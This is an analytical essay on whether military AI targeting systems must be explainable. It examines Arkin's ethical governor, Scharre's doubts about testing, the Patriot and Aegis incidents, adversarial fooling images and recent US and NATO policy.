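# Arguments that reliable military AI need not be explainable: Arkin, Scharre and later writers

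## What reliability and explanation mean for a weapon, and what is in dispute

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to find, identify and sometimes attack targets. Many of these systems learn from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer, and often even their makers cannot trace how such a system gets from a sensor image to a conclusion. Governments and humanitarian organisations have therefore asked that military AI be explainable. Some writers on the ethics and law of war disagree, arguing that people should judge a weapon by how it performs and that nobody need be able to explain its decisions. Much of the material for that view comes from two books, though neither defends all of it: *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009), by the roboticist Ronald Arkin, and *Army of None* (2018), by Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who led the group that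 drafted the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons.

### Three properties of one system

Suppose a drone carries a camera and an AI system that sorts vehicles into hostile and civilian. The system marks a truck on a mountain road as hostile. In trials it correctly sorted 98 of every 100 vehicles of each kind. But the crew has no way to find out why it marked this truck. The screen shows only a red box and a confidence score, and the engineers who built the system could not tell them more.

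**Reliability** is how often a system does what its designers intend under stated conditions. The 98 per cent is a measure of reliability, and the conditions matter because the share of red boxes that fall on hostile vehicles depends on how common those vehicles are. If half the vehicles in the trial were hostile, about 98 of every 100 red boxes fell on a hostile vehicle. If the same system is used on a road where only one vehicle in 50 is hostile, then 20 of every 1,000 vehicles are hostile, and the system marks 19.6 of them on average. It also marks 2 per cent of the 980 civilian vehicles, which is another 19.6. Half the marked vehicles are now civilian, although the system's error rate has not changed.

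**Predictability** is how well a user can foresee what a system will do in a given situation, whether or not the user knows why. In a 2020 report for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, Arthur Holland Michel imagined a drone that maps a network of tunnels. Nobody can predict exactly what it will do, because nobody knows what is in the tunnels. The philosopher Nathan Wood (2024), in *Explainable AI in the military domain*, replies that the same is true of a soldier whom a commander sends into those tunnels, and that predictability should be judged by whether people can foresee the drone's response to each thing it might meet.

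**Explainability** is the degree to which people can learn, in terms they understand, why a system produced a given output. A system is **opaque**, or a black box, when people can observe its inputs and outputs but cannot follow how it gets from one to the other. Sometimes this is because the program has too many interacting parts for anyone to work through. In other cases, as Wood notes of systems that use machine learning, there may be no reasoning in a form that a person could follow.

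A system can easily have some of these properties and lack others. The truck-marking system is reliable without being explainable. It is also fairly predictable if its crew has learned over months that it goes wrong when dust coats a vehicle. If nobody can find a pattern in its errors, it is just as reliable, but the crew cannot tell when to distrust it. A cruder system that marked every pickup with a roof rack would be easy to predict and explain, but useless on a road where many farmers drive such pickups.

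An **autonomous weapon** is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. The truck-marking system is not one so long as a person decides whether to fire, but the same software would become part of one if it were connected to a missile release. This boundary is disputed. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, would treat the software that fuses sensor data and picks targets as a weapon system in itself. An autonomous weapon also need not be opaque. Anti-radiation missiles, which home in on enemy radar emissions, have selected their own targets for decades with little or no AI. The argument over explanation is about opaque systems, whether or not they are autonomous weapons.

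### Who needs the explanation

"Why did it mark the truck?" is a different question depending on who asks it.

An engineer wants an explanation in order to repair the system. If it responded to the shadow under the truck, the engineer has weeks to collect new training images and retrain it. A weapon reviewer, the lawyer or official who advises a state on whether it may adopt the system, cares less about this truck than about what the system generally responds to and when it stops being reliable. The commander has perhaps a minute before the attack to decide whether to trust the system's mark on this truck in this place. If the truck turns out to have been carrying a family, an investigator needs a record of what the system detected and who relied on it.

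An explanation that is useful to one person may be useless to another. A full trace of the computation could help an engineer but would only slow a commander down. Whether military AI must be explainable therefore has no single answer, and some of the disagreement is less deep than it seems. Wood, for instance, wants explanations for engineers and troubleshooters but doubts their value to the people who use the weapon in battle.

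### The legal rules

The rules that matter most here govern attacks, whatever weapon the attacker uses.

**Distinction** requires attackers to tell military targets from civilians and to attack only military targets. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, the main treaty on the subject, requires attackers to presume that a person is a civilian if there is doubt.

**Proportionality** forbids an attack when the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage. This takes judgment, since no formula converts a destroyed radar into a number of lives. But commanders already use systematic methods to estimate civilian harm, and Salmanowitz (2018) reports in *Explainable AI and the Legality of Autonomous Weapon Systems* that some scholars therefore think programmers could set thresholds in advance.

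**Precautions in attack** are the feasible steps an attacker must take to spare civilians, such as rechecking the target or waiting until a street empties.

A **weapon review** takes place before a weapon is used. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires a state that develops or adopts a new weapon to determine whether its use would break international law "in some or all circumstances". The United States has not ratified the protocol but requires legal reviews under its own policy. A reviewer first asks whether the weapon is unlawful by nature, for example because nobody can direct it at a lawful target. Few opaque systems would fail on that ground alone, and most of the legal argument concerns particular uses.

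Salmanowitz gives the example of loitering munitions, which circle over an area looking for targets. Some detect and attack only radars, and cannot recognise civilians standing beside a radar. It is easy to explain why such a weapon dives where it does, and it may hit radars very reliably, but whether the attack is lawful still depends on what the commander knew about who was nearby.

### Who asks for explainability, and in what words

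In 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of war, made a formal but non-binding recommendation that states prohibit autonomous weapons whose design or use leaves people unable to understand, predict and explain their effects sufficiently. The recommendation concerns the weapon's *effects*. A commander might be able to explain why a strike hit a certain building at a certain time without knowing anything about how the software weighed the pixels.

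The five ethical principles for AI that the US Defense Department adopted in February 2020 do not use the word "explainable". The closest principle is "Traceable", which requires relevant personnel to have an "appropriate understanding of the technology, development processes, and operational methods". The word does appear in the department's directive on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). Under the directive, designers must choose technologies and data sources that are transparent to, auditable by and "explainable by relevant ...".

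The directive requires the relevant personnel to be able to explain the technologies and data sources, which is less than requiring them to explain why the system marked one truck. It does not identify these personnel, who could be engineers. For operators, the department requires an interface that trained people readily understand, with clear feedback on the system's status. Its officials must also check a system's reliability under realistic conditions before fielding it. Their checklist has no separate entry for explainability, only a general one for consistency with the ethical principles. If the department fielded the truck-marking system, it could probably argue that it had complied, provided its engineers could explain the training data and methods.

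"Explainability and traceability" is one of six principles that the NATO allies adopted in October 2021 and kept when they revised their AI strategy in 2024. It commits them to making AI applications appropriately understandable and transparent, including through review methods, sources and procedures. The word "appropriately" lets each ally decide how much understanding is enough, and for whom. The principle is a political commitment and creates no treaty obligation.

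On 5 June 2026, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump ordered an update of Directive 3000.09 within 90 days. The deadline was 3 September, but no replacement appears to have been published by early December. The January 2023 wording is therefore the latest public version, though it is uncertain whether it is still in force. A revision might follow the order, which calls for systems that are "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable" and defines reliability as the ability to "perform as required, without failure, under given conditions". The list does not include explainability, and an update could keep or drop the 2023 clause without contradicting the order.

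Testing may be cut back at the same time. A week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the defense secretary to ask how the department would manage the risks if a revision compressed testing and evaluation. This matters for the performance view, because anyone who gives up explanation has to rely more on tests.

In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would require autonomous weapons to keep records of target selection data and logic, as the Arms Control Association reported in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Those records would mainly help investigators. The draft would also make the Pentagon's independent testing office responsible for ensuring that these systems work as anticipated. The same year, the Pentagon had proposed cutting that office's budget by two thirds. The House committee's version was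 less detailed and left more to the Pentagon, and in the summer the Arms Control Association considered it uncertain whether the Senate rules would pass Congress.

### The case for requiring explanations

The best argument for the demand for explainability starts from testing, where two systems can earn the same score for very different reasons. Suppose one recognises the gun mount on a hostile truck, while the other relies on mud because the hostile trucks at the test range were always muddy. On a wet day in a farming district, every drone that carries the second system will mark muddy tractors as hostile. This is a **shared failure**, a fault that makes every copy of a system err in the same way under the same conditions. An explanation could reveal that the system relies on mud before anyone is killed.

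Salmanowitz makes the legal version of this case. She grants that explanations would not improve a weapon's ability to tell civilians from fighters, but argues that they would show testers the limits of that ability by revealing which cues the weapon relied on and how it handled unfamiliar situations. On proportionality, she cites an Army lawyer's view that much depends on whether the commander is confident in the system's analysis. A commander who can see that the system held fire because too many civilians were close by has some basis for confidence. She also suggests that programmers could allow an attack only if the explanation meets set criteria.

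Her other argument concerns responsibility. The Pentagon holds that the law of war binds people, not weapons, so whoever uses a weapon is responsible for the result. If that person studied the system's explanations in simulation and then chose which tasks to give it, investigators can trace a bad outcome back to that choice. If the system is a black box, they may be unable to tell what went wrong, and the commander can plausibly say that nobody could have foreseen it.

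Salmanowitz was writing in 2018, when DARPA, the US military's research agency, was about to assess the first phase of its explainable AI programme, and she made her conclusions conditional on that work succeeding. The condition matters because an explanation that misstates what drove the system's output would give the commander unfounded confidence. But the mud problem does not depend on any particular technique. If test results cannot distinguish a sound system from a lucky one, some other evidence is needed to do so.

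### The opposing argument

The argument on the other side runs as follows.

1. The law of war judges what attackers do and the effects of their attacks. It sets no requirement for the inner workings of a weapon.
2. Testing can show that a system performs well enough to meet the law under the conditions in which commanders will use it.
3. Armed forces already rely on people who cannot fully explain their own decisions.
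4. Therefore a military may use a system that performs well enough even if nobody can explain its decisions.

The conclusion is only that explanation is not required, so someone who accepts it can still think explanations are useful and worth spending resources on.

The claim about the law is mostly right, but the rules on proportionality and precautions depend partly on what a person knew and had reason to believe. Proportionality depends on the harm an attacker expects, and precautions depend on what an attacker could feasibly have done. A defender of the argument can answer that a long test record is a good reason to believe something, and often a better one than a plausible account of the system's reasoning. I think that answer succeeds if the testing is good enough, so the argument depends mostly on the claim about testing.

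The appeal to human decision-makers shows only that the lack of a full explanation does not in itself disqualify a decision-maker. One can accept this without accepting the **human comparison standard**, the view that a machine is acceptable whenever it makes fewer wrongful attacks than people would in the same task.

Arkin judges a machine's conduct by the law and compares machines with soldiers, but he does not argue for opaque weapons. His design follows coded rules, reports its reasons, and includes an "ethical governor", a component that blocks any lethal action those rules do not permit. Scharre is also concerned with how weapons behave and makes reliability the central question, but he doubts that testing can settle it and rejects "better than a human" as the standard. Wood comes closest to accepting all three premises, at least for the people who take a weapon into battle. He thinks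 that training and testing can make an opaque system predictable enough for them, and that humans are opaque too. He still wants the system's designers to have as much explanation as they can get.

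## Arkin's case that machines could obey the laws of war better than soldiers

Ronald Arkin's *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* came out of a three-year project for the US Army Research Office. In it, Arkin argues that robots could one day obey the law of war better than soldiers do, and sets out a design for software that would make a robot follow that law.

In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, an article drawn mainly from the book, Arkin grants that no robot will behave perfectly in battle, but he is convinced that robots can behave more ethically than human soldiers. Even an imperfect machine would then save civilian lives, which he considers reason enough to pursue the research.

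### Why a robot might behave better

A robot does not have to protect itself. Suppose a car fails to slow down at a checkpoint. A soldier who waits to find out whether it carries a bomb may die, so he may shoot early and kill a family. A commander can accept the loss of a robot, so it could hold its fire until the evidence was clearer. Arkin, Wagner and Duncan (2009), in *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, conclude that an ethical robot must give civilian lives priority over its own survival, though they admit that nobody can guarantee its makers will build it that way. The advantage also shrinks when soldiers are next to the robot, because the design allows it to defend them.

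Arkin argues that designers can build robots without fear, anger or the wish for revenge, all of which he connects with war crimes. Robots also need not share people's tendency under stress to fit new information to what they already expect, which may have contributed to the US Navy's shooting down of an Iranian airliner in 1988. Arkin adds that future sensors, such as radar that penetrates walls, could let robots detect things that soldiers cannot see, and that computers can combine reports from many sources faster than people can. He also suggests that a robot serving in a human unit might report violations by any side, which could discourage them.

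Removing emotion does less to prevent killing that is carried out as policy. *Crimes of Dispassion*, an article on autonomous weapons, points out that systematic violence marked some of the most destructive episodes in modern history, including colonial warfare and genocide. Arkin and colleagues partly answer this objection by arguing that a robot should refuse an unlawful order, but a government planning a massacre would be unlikely to install rules that made its robots refuse.

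### What the Army surveys show about soldiers

Arkin's evidence that soldiers could behave better comes from an anonymous mental health survey of 1,320 soldiers and 447 Marines, which the US Army ran in Iraq in 2006. He reports that about 10 per cent said they had mistreated civilians, by damaging property or by hitting or kicking someone unnecessarily. Only 47 per cent of the soldiers and 38 per cent of the Marines agreed that non-combatants deserved dignity and respect. Well over a third of each group would allow torture to save a comrade or to get important information.

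The Army repeated the questions a year later, in September and October 2007, and 2,279 soldiers in Iraq completed the survey (U.S. Army Office of the Surgeon General, *Mental Health Advisory Team (MHAT) V*, 2008). The table shows the share who reported each kind of conduct at least once, with both years' figures adjusted to represent a male junior soldier nine months into his deployment. Rules of engagement are a force's own orders about when its members may fire.

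| Reported conduct | 2006 | 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Insulted or cursed non-combatants | 34.6% | 33.0% |
| Damaged or destroyed property unnecessarily | 10.9% | 13.6% |
| Hit or kicked a non-combatant unnecessarily | 5.3% | 6.1% |
| Unit "modified" the rules of engagement | 10.0% | 7.4% |
| Unit "ignored" the rules of engagement | 5.7% | 4.3% |

Only the fall in "modified" rules was statistically significant. Local medical staff and commanders had picked the respondents to suit the demands of operations, so the sample was not random, and most of it came from combat units. Nobody had validated the ethics questions. The Surgeon General's team concentrated on what soldiers said they had done and put little weight on their attitudes, because social psychology research had found the direct link between attitudes and behaviour "quite weak".

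The Army's acting surgeon general had used the same distinction to defend the troops when the 2006 results came out. In the U.S. Army's *Defense Department Releases Mental Health Assessment Findings*, she said that the troops who had such thoughts did not act on them or mistreat any non-combatants. She was right that approving of torture is different from torturing someone, but the survey could not show that nobody had acted on such thoughts, and about one respondent in ten admitted to some mistreatment.

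A more serious gap for Arkin's argument is that none of the five conduct questions covers unlawful killing. The surveys suggest that some soldiers needlessly insult and hit people and destroy property, but they don't measure how often soldiers carry out wrongful attacks, so nobody can say what rate a machine would have to beat.

Soldiers' conduct can also improve. *Effectiveness of battlefield-ethics training during combat deployment* (Warner, Appenzeller and colleagues, 2011) reports on a brigade in Iraq whose leaders took their soldiers through 60 to 90 minutes of discussion based on film clips. The share of soldiers who reported damaging property unnecessarily fell from 13.6 per cent of 397 before the training to 5.0 per cent of 421 three months afterwards. The study had no untrained group for comparison, so other changes during the deployment may explain part of the fall. Frequent and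 intense combat was the strongest predictor of unethical conduct in the study, which fits Arkin's view that the conditions of battle cause much of soldiers' misconduct.

### How the ethical governor works

Arkin's ethical governor is a check between the part of the robot that proposes an attack and the part that fires. His laboratory built a prototype for a simulated drone.

1. The drone's control software proposes to attack a target.
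2. The governor turns sensor data and mission information into simple statements, such as "target is within the kill zone" or "target is near a cultural landmark". The drone counts a target as identified only if a certainty score exceeds a threshold that people set before the mission.
3. The governor retrieves the rules in force. Prohibitions come from the law of war and the rules of engagement. Obligations, such as an order to attack enemy convoys, come from the rules of engagement.
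4. If any prohibition applies, the governor blocks the attack.
5. If none applies, it looks for an obligation to attack, and blocks the attack if it finds none. A lawful target is therefore not enough.
6. It searches the available weapons and release points for an effective attack that does the least harm to civilians. If even the best option would do too much harm for a target of that importance, it blocks the attack.

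When the governor blocks an attack, the drone resumes its mission and the operator receives a notice of the rule at stake. The sixth step depends on a table that sets five levels of military necessity against four levels of expected damage. The laboratory made up the table's values for the demonstration, but for a real weapon someone would have to make these judgments about proportionality in advance.

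One test scenario was based on a 2006 event in which the US military declined to bomb Taliban fighters at a funeral. In the simulation, the drone finds a group of enemy fighters in a cemetery inside its kill zone, and the control software proposes an attack. The governor blocks it because one of the coded rules forbids attacking an identified target near a cultural landmark. The rule includes a plain-language description and a note that it comes from the law of war, so the operator can find out which rule stopped the attack and where that rule comes from.

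Before the mission, a separate component called the responsibility advisor checks the operator's authority and training and offers missions that a superior has already approved. It then lists in plain text each obligation to use force and any prohibition that has changed since the operator's training. The operator accepts these one at a time, then types their name to take responsibility. If the design allows anyone to override a prohibition, two people must authorise the override after seeing which rules it would break, and a record goes to military lawyers and international authorities.

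Arkin and colleagues present the advisor as a response to the philosopher Robert Sparrow, who had argued that it would be unjust to hold a commander responsible for a fully autonomous robot's war crimes. In their feasibility test, an experimenter played a novice user and the advisor displayed the correct obligations and prohibitions. The test did not measure whether operators would make better decisions.

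### Whether the argument covers opaque systems

Arkin accepts a form of the human comparison standard, but his work does not support the claim that explanation is unnecessary. Arkin and colleagues require the system to give "reasonable explanations" for its lethal actions and for its refusals to act. They also advise against building any of the ethical components with "subsymbolic" machine learning, which stores what a system has learned in a form that people cannot read as rules. One component may adjust the rules based on experience, but only between missions, and the operator must receive an explanation of every change.

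These explanations cover the rules the governor applied better than the facts it applied them to. The governor receives "target identified" as an input. If the truck-marking system supplied that input, the governor could report that it allowed the attack because a hostile vehicle was in the kill zone and no hospital stood nearby, but not why the system had classified the truck as hostile.

Part of Arkin's case also applies to a learned system with no coded rules. Such a system has no life to protect or friends to avenge, and it can use the same sensors. But Arkin expects his robot to obey the law because people have written the law into it and can inspect what they wrote. Without coded rules, only a record of good performance could justify that confidence. Defenders of opaque weapons can therefore use Arkin's standard, but they need their own evidence that a weapon meets it.

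Some of the autonomous weapons now in use look very different from Arkin's design. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, describes a swarm of ten drones that killed at least two soldiers near Bakhmut, in eastern Ukraine, in 2024. The drones' maker said of the area selected for the attack, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead." In July 2026 a Russian drone killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine. According to Moffett (2026), in *Faster, not wiser*, the drone's developers had trained it to attack fuel canisters, and it miscalculated its path and exploded near people running for shelter. A governor might have prevented the drone from treating every fuel canister as a military target, if someone had written that rule, but it would not have corrected the flight path.

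### Better than human and good enough

Arkin's comparison with real soldiers helps answer critics who judge machines against soldiers who never err. The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller (2023) argues that critiques of autonomous weapons assume an idealised human who perceives the world accurately and understands it rationally. Real soldiers are a fairer baseline, but a machine that performs better than they do may still be unacceptable.

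In an illustrative case with invented numbers, 50 of the 1,000 people in a district are combatants. A machine wrongly marks 1 per cent of the civilians as combatants and finds 95 per cent of the real combatants, while soldiers wrongly mark 3 per cent and find 90 per cent. The lower half of the table shows the results for a district with only 5 combatants.

| | Civilians marked | Combatants marked | Civilian share of those marked |
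|---|---|---|---|
| 50 combatants: machine | 9.5 | 47.5 | 17% |
| 50 combatants: soldiers | 28.5 | 45 | 39% |
| 5 combatants: machine | 9.95 | 4.75 | 68% |
| 5 combatants: soldiers | 29.85 | 4.5 | 87% |

The machine does better than the soldiers in both districts, but in the second, about two thirds of the people it marks are civilians. This leaves a great deal of doubt about whether any marked person is a combatant, and people must be presumed civilians when there is doubt. The soldiers' worse performance would not make it lawful to attack someone based on the mark alone.

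The comparison also assumes that commanders use the machine no more often than they would use soldiers. If it was so cheap that they screened three times as many people in districts like the first, it would wrongly mark 28.5 civilians, the same number as the soldiers.

Commanders could raise Arkin's certainty threshold in places with few combatants. This would protect civilians only if the certainty score was accurate in that place, and the machine would miss more combatants.

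In the opinion survey that Arkin (2009) describes in *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment*, 66 per cent of participants wanted robots held to higher ethical standards than soldiers. The typical participant was a young Western man who liked robots, so the sample does not represent the public, but hostility to robots is unlikely to explain the result.

### Surrender, perception and mistaken fire

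A fighter stops being a lawful target the moment he surrenders, and Sparrow has stressed how hard it is to build a machine that can recognise surrender and intent. Raised hands are easy to interpret, but a man who drops his rifle and runs may be giving up or going for another weapon.

In Arkin's design, the governor reclassifies a target who surrenders as a non-combatant and notifies friendly troops to take him prisoner. But other software must first recognise the surrender from the sensor data, and Arkin's work on the governor assumes that accurate recognition will eventually be possible. He lists telling combatants from non-combatants among the "daunting problems" that remain, but argues that an uncertain robot can hold its fire and manoeuvre for a better look. That works when the robot is unsure, but it doesn't protect people the robot misidentifies with high confidence.

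People can also be confident and wrong. Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, recalls leading a US Army Ranger platoon in the mountains of Afghanistan in August 2009. Twenty hours into a firefight, radio intercepts indicated the enemy was closing in. His snipers reported movement and his machine-gun team confirmed it, so he authorised them to fire. They fired on the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded.

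Nothing in Ramos's account suggests anger or revenge, and a calmer decision-maker with the same reports might well have made the same mistake. The incident also gives Arkin some support, since Ramos thinks AI might have changed the outcome by combining the sensor feeds and flagging contradictions. But he wants such a system to inform the officer, not make the decision. He argues that soldiers in close ground combat have to infer intent from context. A child crouching by a road could be playing, hurt or planting a bomb. He accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, where the surroundings are less confusing. His story is good evidence that agreement between sources can mislead, but it cannot establish his larger claim that AI is structurally unable to replace human judgment on the ground.

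### A moratorium, but not a ban

In *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, Arkin supports a moratorium on deploying lethal autonomous systems until the technology meets international standards, but he opposes a ban because it could end research that might save civilians. In a published debate in 2015, he called the current level of civilian casualties "utterly and wholly unacceptable" and proposed limiting autonomous weapons to high-intensity wars between states and to specialised missions such as clearing rooms, countering snipers or guarding the perimeter of a demilitarised zone.

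These limits make more sense given the numbers above. In a closed military zone, a large share of the people who appear may be combatants, so a given error rate does the least damage there. Room clearing is harder to defend by this reasoning because families may be living there, and it is the kind of close combat in which Ramos trusts machines least.

Others would prohibit such weapons however well they performed. The ICRC's *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026), a blog post from 3 December, calls for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, which would rule out Arkin's sentry even if it made very few mistakes. *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason* (2025), a reply to Heller, says the moral problem is that the machine takes over a role that had rested on human judgment. That objection applies even if the machine makes fewer errors. Arkin's case depends on error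 rates, but neither the Army surveys nor his simulated drone provided them.

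## Scharre on reliability and the limits of testing

In *Army of None*, Scharre accepts much of the case for judging weapons by their performance, but doubts that tests could supply the error rates Arkin's argument depends on. He argues that a weapon can have an excellent test record even though its owners don't know how it will behave in war.

### What the book offers the performance view

Scharre interprets distinction and proportionality as rules about effects on the battlefield, "not the decision-making process". Soldiers have always decided whether to fire, but he finds nothing in the law of war that forbids a machine from doing so. The machine need not make legal judgments, provided people use it lawfully. A simple weapon that attacks submarines could satisfy proportionality without being able to weigh civilian harm, because there are no civilians to harm deep in the open sea.

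Scharre suggests that if autonomous weapons became more precise and reliable than people, the legal duty to take feasible precautions could oblige commanders to use them. Something similar has happened with bombing. In the Second World War, bombers had to drop more than 9,000 bombs for a 90 per cent chance of destroying an average-sized target. Some guided bombs now land within five feet of their target, and Human Rights Watch has argued that firing indiscriminate rockets into populated areas violates the law of war. Scharre notes that this position effectively requires precision weapons.

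He also thinks moral arguments about the consequences of autonomous weapons "hinge primarily on the reliability" of those weapons. Reliability depends on institutions as well as engineering, so someone could believe thorough testing would make a weapon safe and still doubt any state would pay for the testing. The Pentagon's proposed cut to its testing office gives that doubt some support.

Testers can measure performance only where people agree on the right answer. They can score driving because a better driver avoids collisions. But reasonable people disagree about how many civilian deaths a target justifies, so testers would have no agreed answers against which to score a machine's proportionality judgments.

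Scharre also says that for an attack to be lawful, whoever approves it must know enough about the target, the surroundings, the weapon and the context to judge whether it is legal. The weapon must operate within narrow enough limits of time and space that those facts are unlikely to change. Persistent land mines fail the second requirement because they go on killing after the war has ended.

A commander can meet the condition without knowing how the software works, but needs to know when it stops working, which is hard to find out if the system is opaque. Scharre thinks it is difficult to understand why a neural network reached a conclusion, but he considers the difficulty of predicting its failures more important.

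### What a clean test record proves

Suppose testers run the truck-marking system through *n* independent trials and it makes no errors. If its true error rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5 per cent when *p* is roughly 3/*n*, so the testers can be 95 per cent confident that the true error rate is no higher than that.

Testers who run 3,000 trials without an error can claim an error rate below 1 in 1,000, although a system that really erred once in 1,000 trials would still have about a 5 per cent chance of passing. A single error during testing raises the upper limit on the error rate to about 4.7 divided by the number of trials, so the testers would need some 4,700 trials to make the same claim. To claim less than one error in a million, they would need three million trials without an error.

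These limits hold only for conditions like those in the trials, so the testers could claim nothing about conditions they left out. If they divided their 3,000 trials equally among ten kinds of terrain and weather, they could claim only that the error rate for any one kind was below 1 in 100.

A rare condition can cause most of a system's errors. Suppose the system errs once in 1,000 trials on clean vehicles but half the time on muddy ones, and that 5 per cent of the vehicles in the war are muddy. Its overall error rate is then about 2.6 per cent, 26 times the rate found in tests on clean vehicles.

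Scharre argues that nobody can list all the relevant conditions in advance. Simulations may cover millions of scenarios, but an autonomous system can enter too many combinations of states to test them all, and testers cannot include situations they have not imagined. In 2007, eight F-22 fighters crossed the International Date Line on their first deployment to the Pacific, and all their onboard computer systems crashed. The pilots lost navigation and some communications, and followed their tanker aircraft back to land. Although the date line was well known, testing had not revealed that crossing it would crash the software.

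Airliners also contain software that nobody can test exhaustively, and people reasonably trust them. But airlines build their safety record on ordinary flights, which closely resemble future ones. Militaries spend most of their time at peace, so they have much less experience of wartime conditions.

### Patriot and Aegis

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US Army's Patriot missile defense system successfully engaged all nine ballistic missiles that Iraq fired at coalition forces. It also shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen.

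The first was a British Tornado descending towards its base in Kuwait. Because of its descent, the Patriot's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile. The signal that should have identified the aircraft as friendly was not working, and nobody had loaded the codes the Patriot needed to recognise it. The crew had seconds to decide, and they fired. Operational testing had already shown that the system could make this mistake, but the Army had not corrected the fault or included it in operators' training.

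The second was an American F/A-18. A Patriot's radar displayed a ballistic missile that did not exist, probably because of interference from another Patriot's radar nearby. The units had spread out along the road to Baghdad in an unusual formation, which may have made their radars overlap. The system was set to fire automatically at ballistic missiles, so when the commander ordered the launchers to become operational, it fired two interceptors. There was no missile to hit, and the interceptors locked on to the jet.

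Testing had found only the first fault. An explanation might have helped in that case, because a crew that knew the computer was relying on the descent might have thought of a landing aircraft. In the second case, the radar data was false, so an accurate explanation of why the track looked like a ballistic missile would probably have made the crew more confident.

The failure rate also depends on what people count. Army investigators counted 12 engagements, three of them friendly fire, and called that 25 per cent rate "unacceptable". In one of the three, an American F-16 had fired on a Patriot, so the Patriots fired wrongly in two of 11 cases. But coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties, and Scharre puts the number of possible encounters between Patriots and aircraft in the millions. The failure rate per encounter was therefore around one in a million, and it would take millions of trials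 to establish a rate that low.

Investigators found that the Patriot community had a culture of "trusting the system without question". Scharre contrasts Patriot crews with the Navy crews that operate Aegis, the system that connects a warship's radar to its weapons. Aegis crews begin helping to write the rules their system follows months before a deployment. Only the captain can activate those rules or delegate that power. When the ship reaches its station, the crew runs the rules with the weapons disabled to see whether anything in the area would make the system fire.

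In its most automatic mode, Aegis can fire without further approval. Scharre watched a crew demonstrate this mode in a simulator. An officer controlled a key that could cut power to the weapons. The officer turned it to allow the shot and turned it back as soon as the missile had launched. The crew also showed that they could destroy a missile in flight.

Scharre does not conclude that less automation is always safer. An Aegis ship, the USS Vincennes, shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, and he blames an overloaded crew. The airliner was broadcasting its identity and flying a normal commercial route, so a system with well-written rules should not have fired on it. The Navy had no similar incident with Aegis in the nearly 30 years between that disaster and his book.

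Scharre doubts that fully autonomous weapons could match this record in war. Aegis crews refine their rules through daily use, but they do so in peacetime. In war, an enemy will look for weaknesses and exploit any it finds until a person notices and responds. A fully autonomous weapon also has no crew beside it to turn the key.

Other military organisations may also be unwilling to match the Navy's level of care. John Hawley, the engineering psychologist who led the Army's three-year review of the Patriot incidents, told Scharre that Patriot crews trained in a "sham environment". The Army judged commanders by how many trained crews they had ready, so commanders who made training harder could miss their targets.

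### Images that fool neural networks

Unlike the Patriot, which followed rules that programmers had written, neural networks learn from examples, and Scharre thinks their failures are harder to foresee. His main evidence comes from the AI researcher Jeff Clune, then at the University of Wyoming. Clune and his colleagues used an object-recognition network to evolve new images of objects. They expected a kind of art, but many of the results looked like static or wavy lines. The network still identified them as things such as a starfish or a cheetah, with more than 99 per cent confidence, and other networks classified them the same way.

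Clune explains fooling images with a field of dots, mostly dark on the left and light on the right. A network trained on these dots learns a boundary between the two groups, and its confidence rises with distance from that boundary. Its answer for the darkest possible dot is therefore a point infinitely far to the left, where the training data has no dots. Fooling images work the same way, because they lie far from the boundary and are unlike anything in the training data.

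Fooling images are a problem for any design that relies on a certainty threshold, including Arkin's ethical governor, because the network misclassifies them with very high confidence. Researchers can also hide fooling patterns in ordinary pictures, where people cannot see them. An enemy who doesn't know the network's internal structure could still use such a pattern to make a weapon attack the wrong target or overlook a real one.

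Decoys fool soldiers too, but other soldiers can usually guess what might work as a decoy. Nobody would guess that a neural network would identify a patch of static as a cheetah. Clune and others tried training networks to reject such images, but they could always find new ones that fooled the networks.

Such attacks also weaken the statistical claim. The 3/*n* rule treats trials as random samples of the conditions in which people will use the system. An enemy does not choose images at random, so testers who see no failures in 3,000 trials on ordinary photographs learn little about how often the system will fail against someone trying to deceive it. They would need to attack the system themselves, and even if every attack failed, they could report only that they had not found one that worked.

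JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government, reached a similar conclusion in 2017 about the networks of the time. In passages that Scharre quotes, the group wrote that the millions or billions of learned parameters make a network's response to all possible inputs "unknowable". It doubted that existing methods for verifying software would work on such systems, and warned that this problem could keep the Pentagon from using them, especially in lethal weapons.

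In 2018, Scharre concluded that it would be "extremely irresponsible" to use the neural networks of the day for autonomous targeting, but he allowed that researchers might design networks without this weakness. Clune advised assuming that any new design would have some other strange flaw. Clune also predicted that someone would use the most powerful systems even if nobody understood them. The Russian drone in Zaporizhzhia suggests that this prediction was right.

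### Why Scharre rejects "better than human"

Scharre calls the argument that machines would make fewer mistakes than people a "red herring". He supports automating any specific task that machines do better, but he treats removing the human supervisor, who can stop the machine when something goes wrong, as a separate decision. An airliner on autopilot, for example, still has a pilot in the cockpit. Scharre would therefore ask how much damage the weapon could do when it fails, and whether that risk is acceptable.

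The potential damage grows when a military fields many copies of the same weapon. In an invented example, 100 crews each make one decision per operation and err independently 2 per cent of the time. In the same example, 100 identical machines share a fault that makes them all err together in 1 per cent of operations, and they make no other mistakes.

| | 100 crews | 100 machines |
|---|---|---|
| Average wrongful attacks per operation | 2 | 1 |
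| Operations with no wrongful attack | 13% | 99% |
| Operations with ten or more | about 1 in 29,000 | 1 in 100 |
| Operations with 100 | practically never | 1 in 100 |

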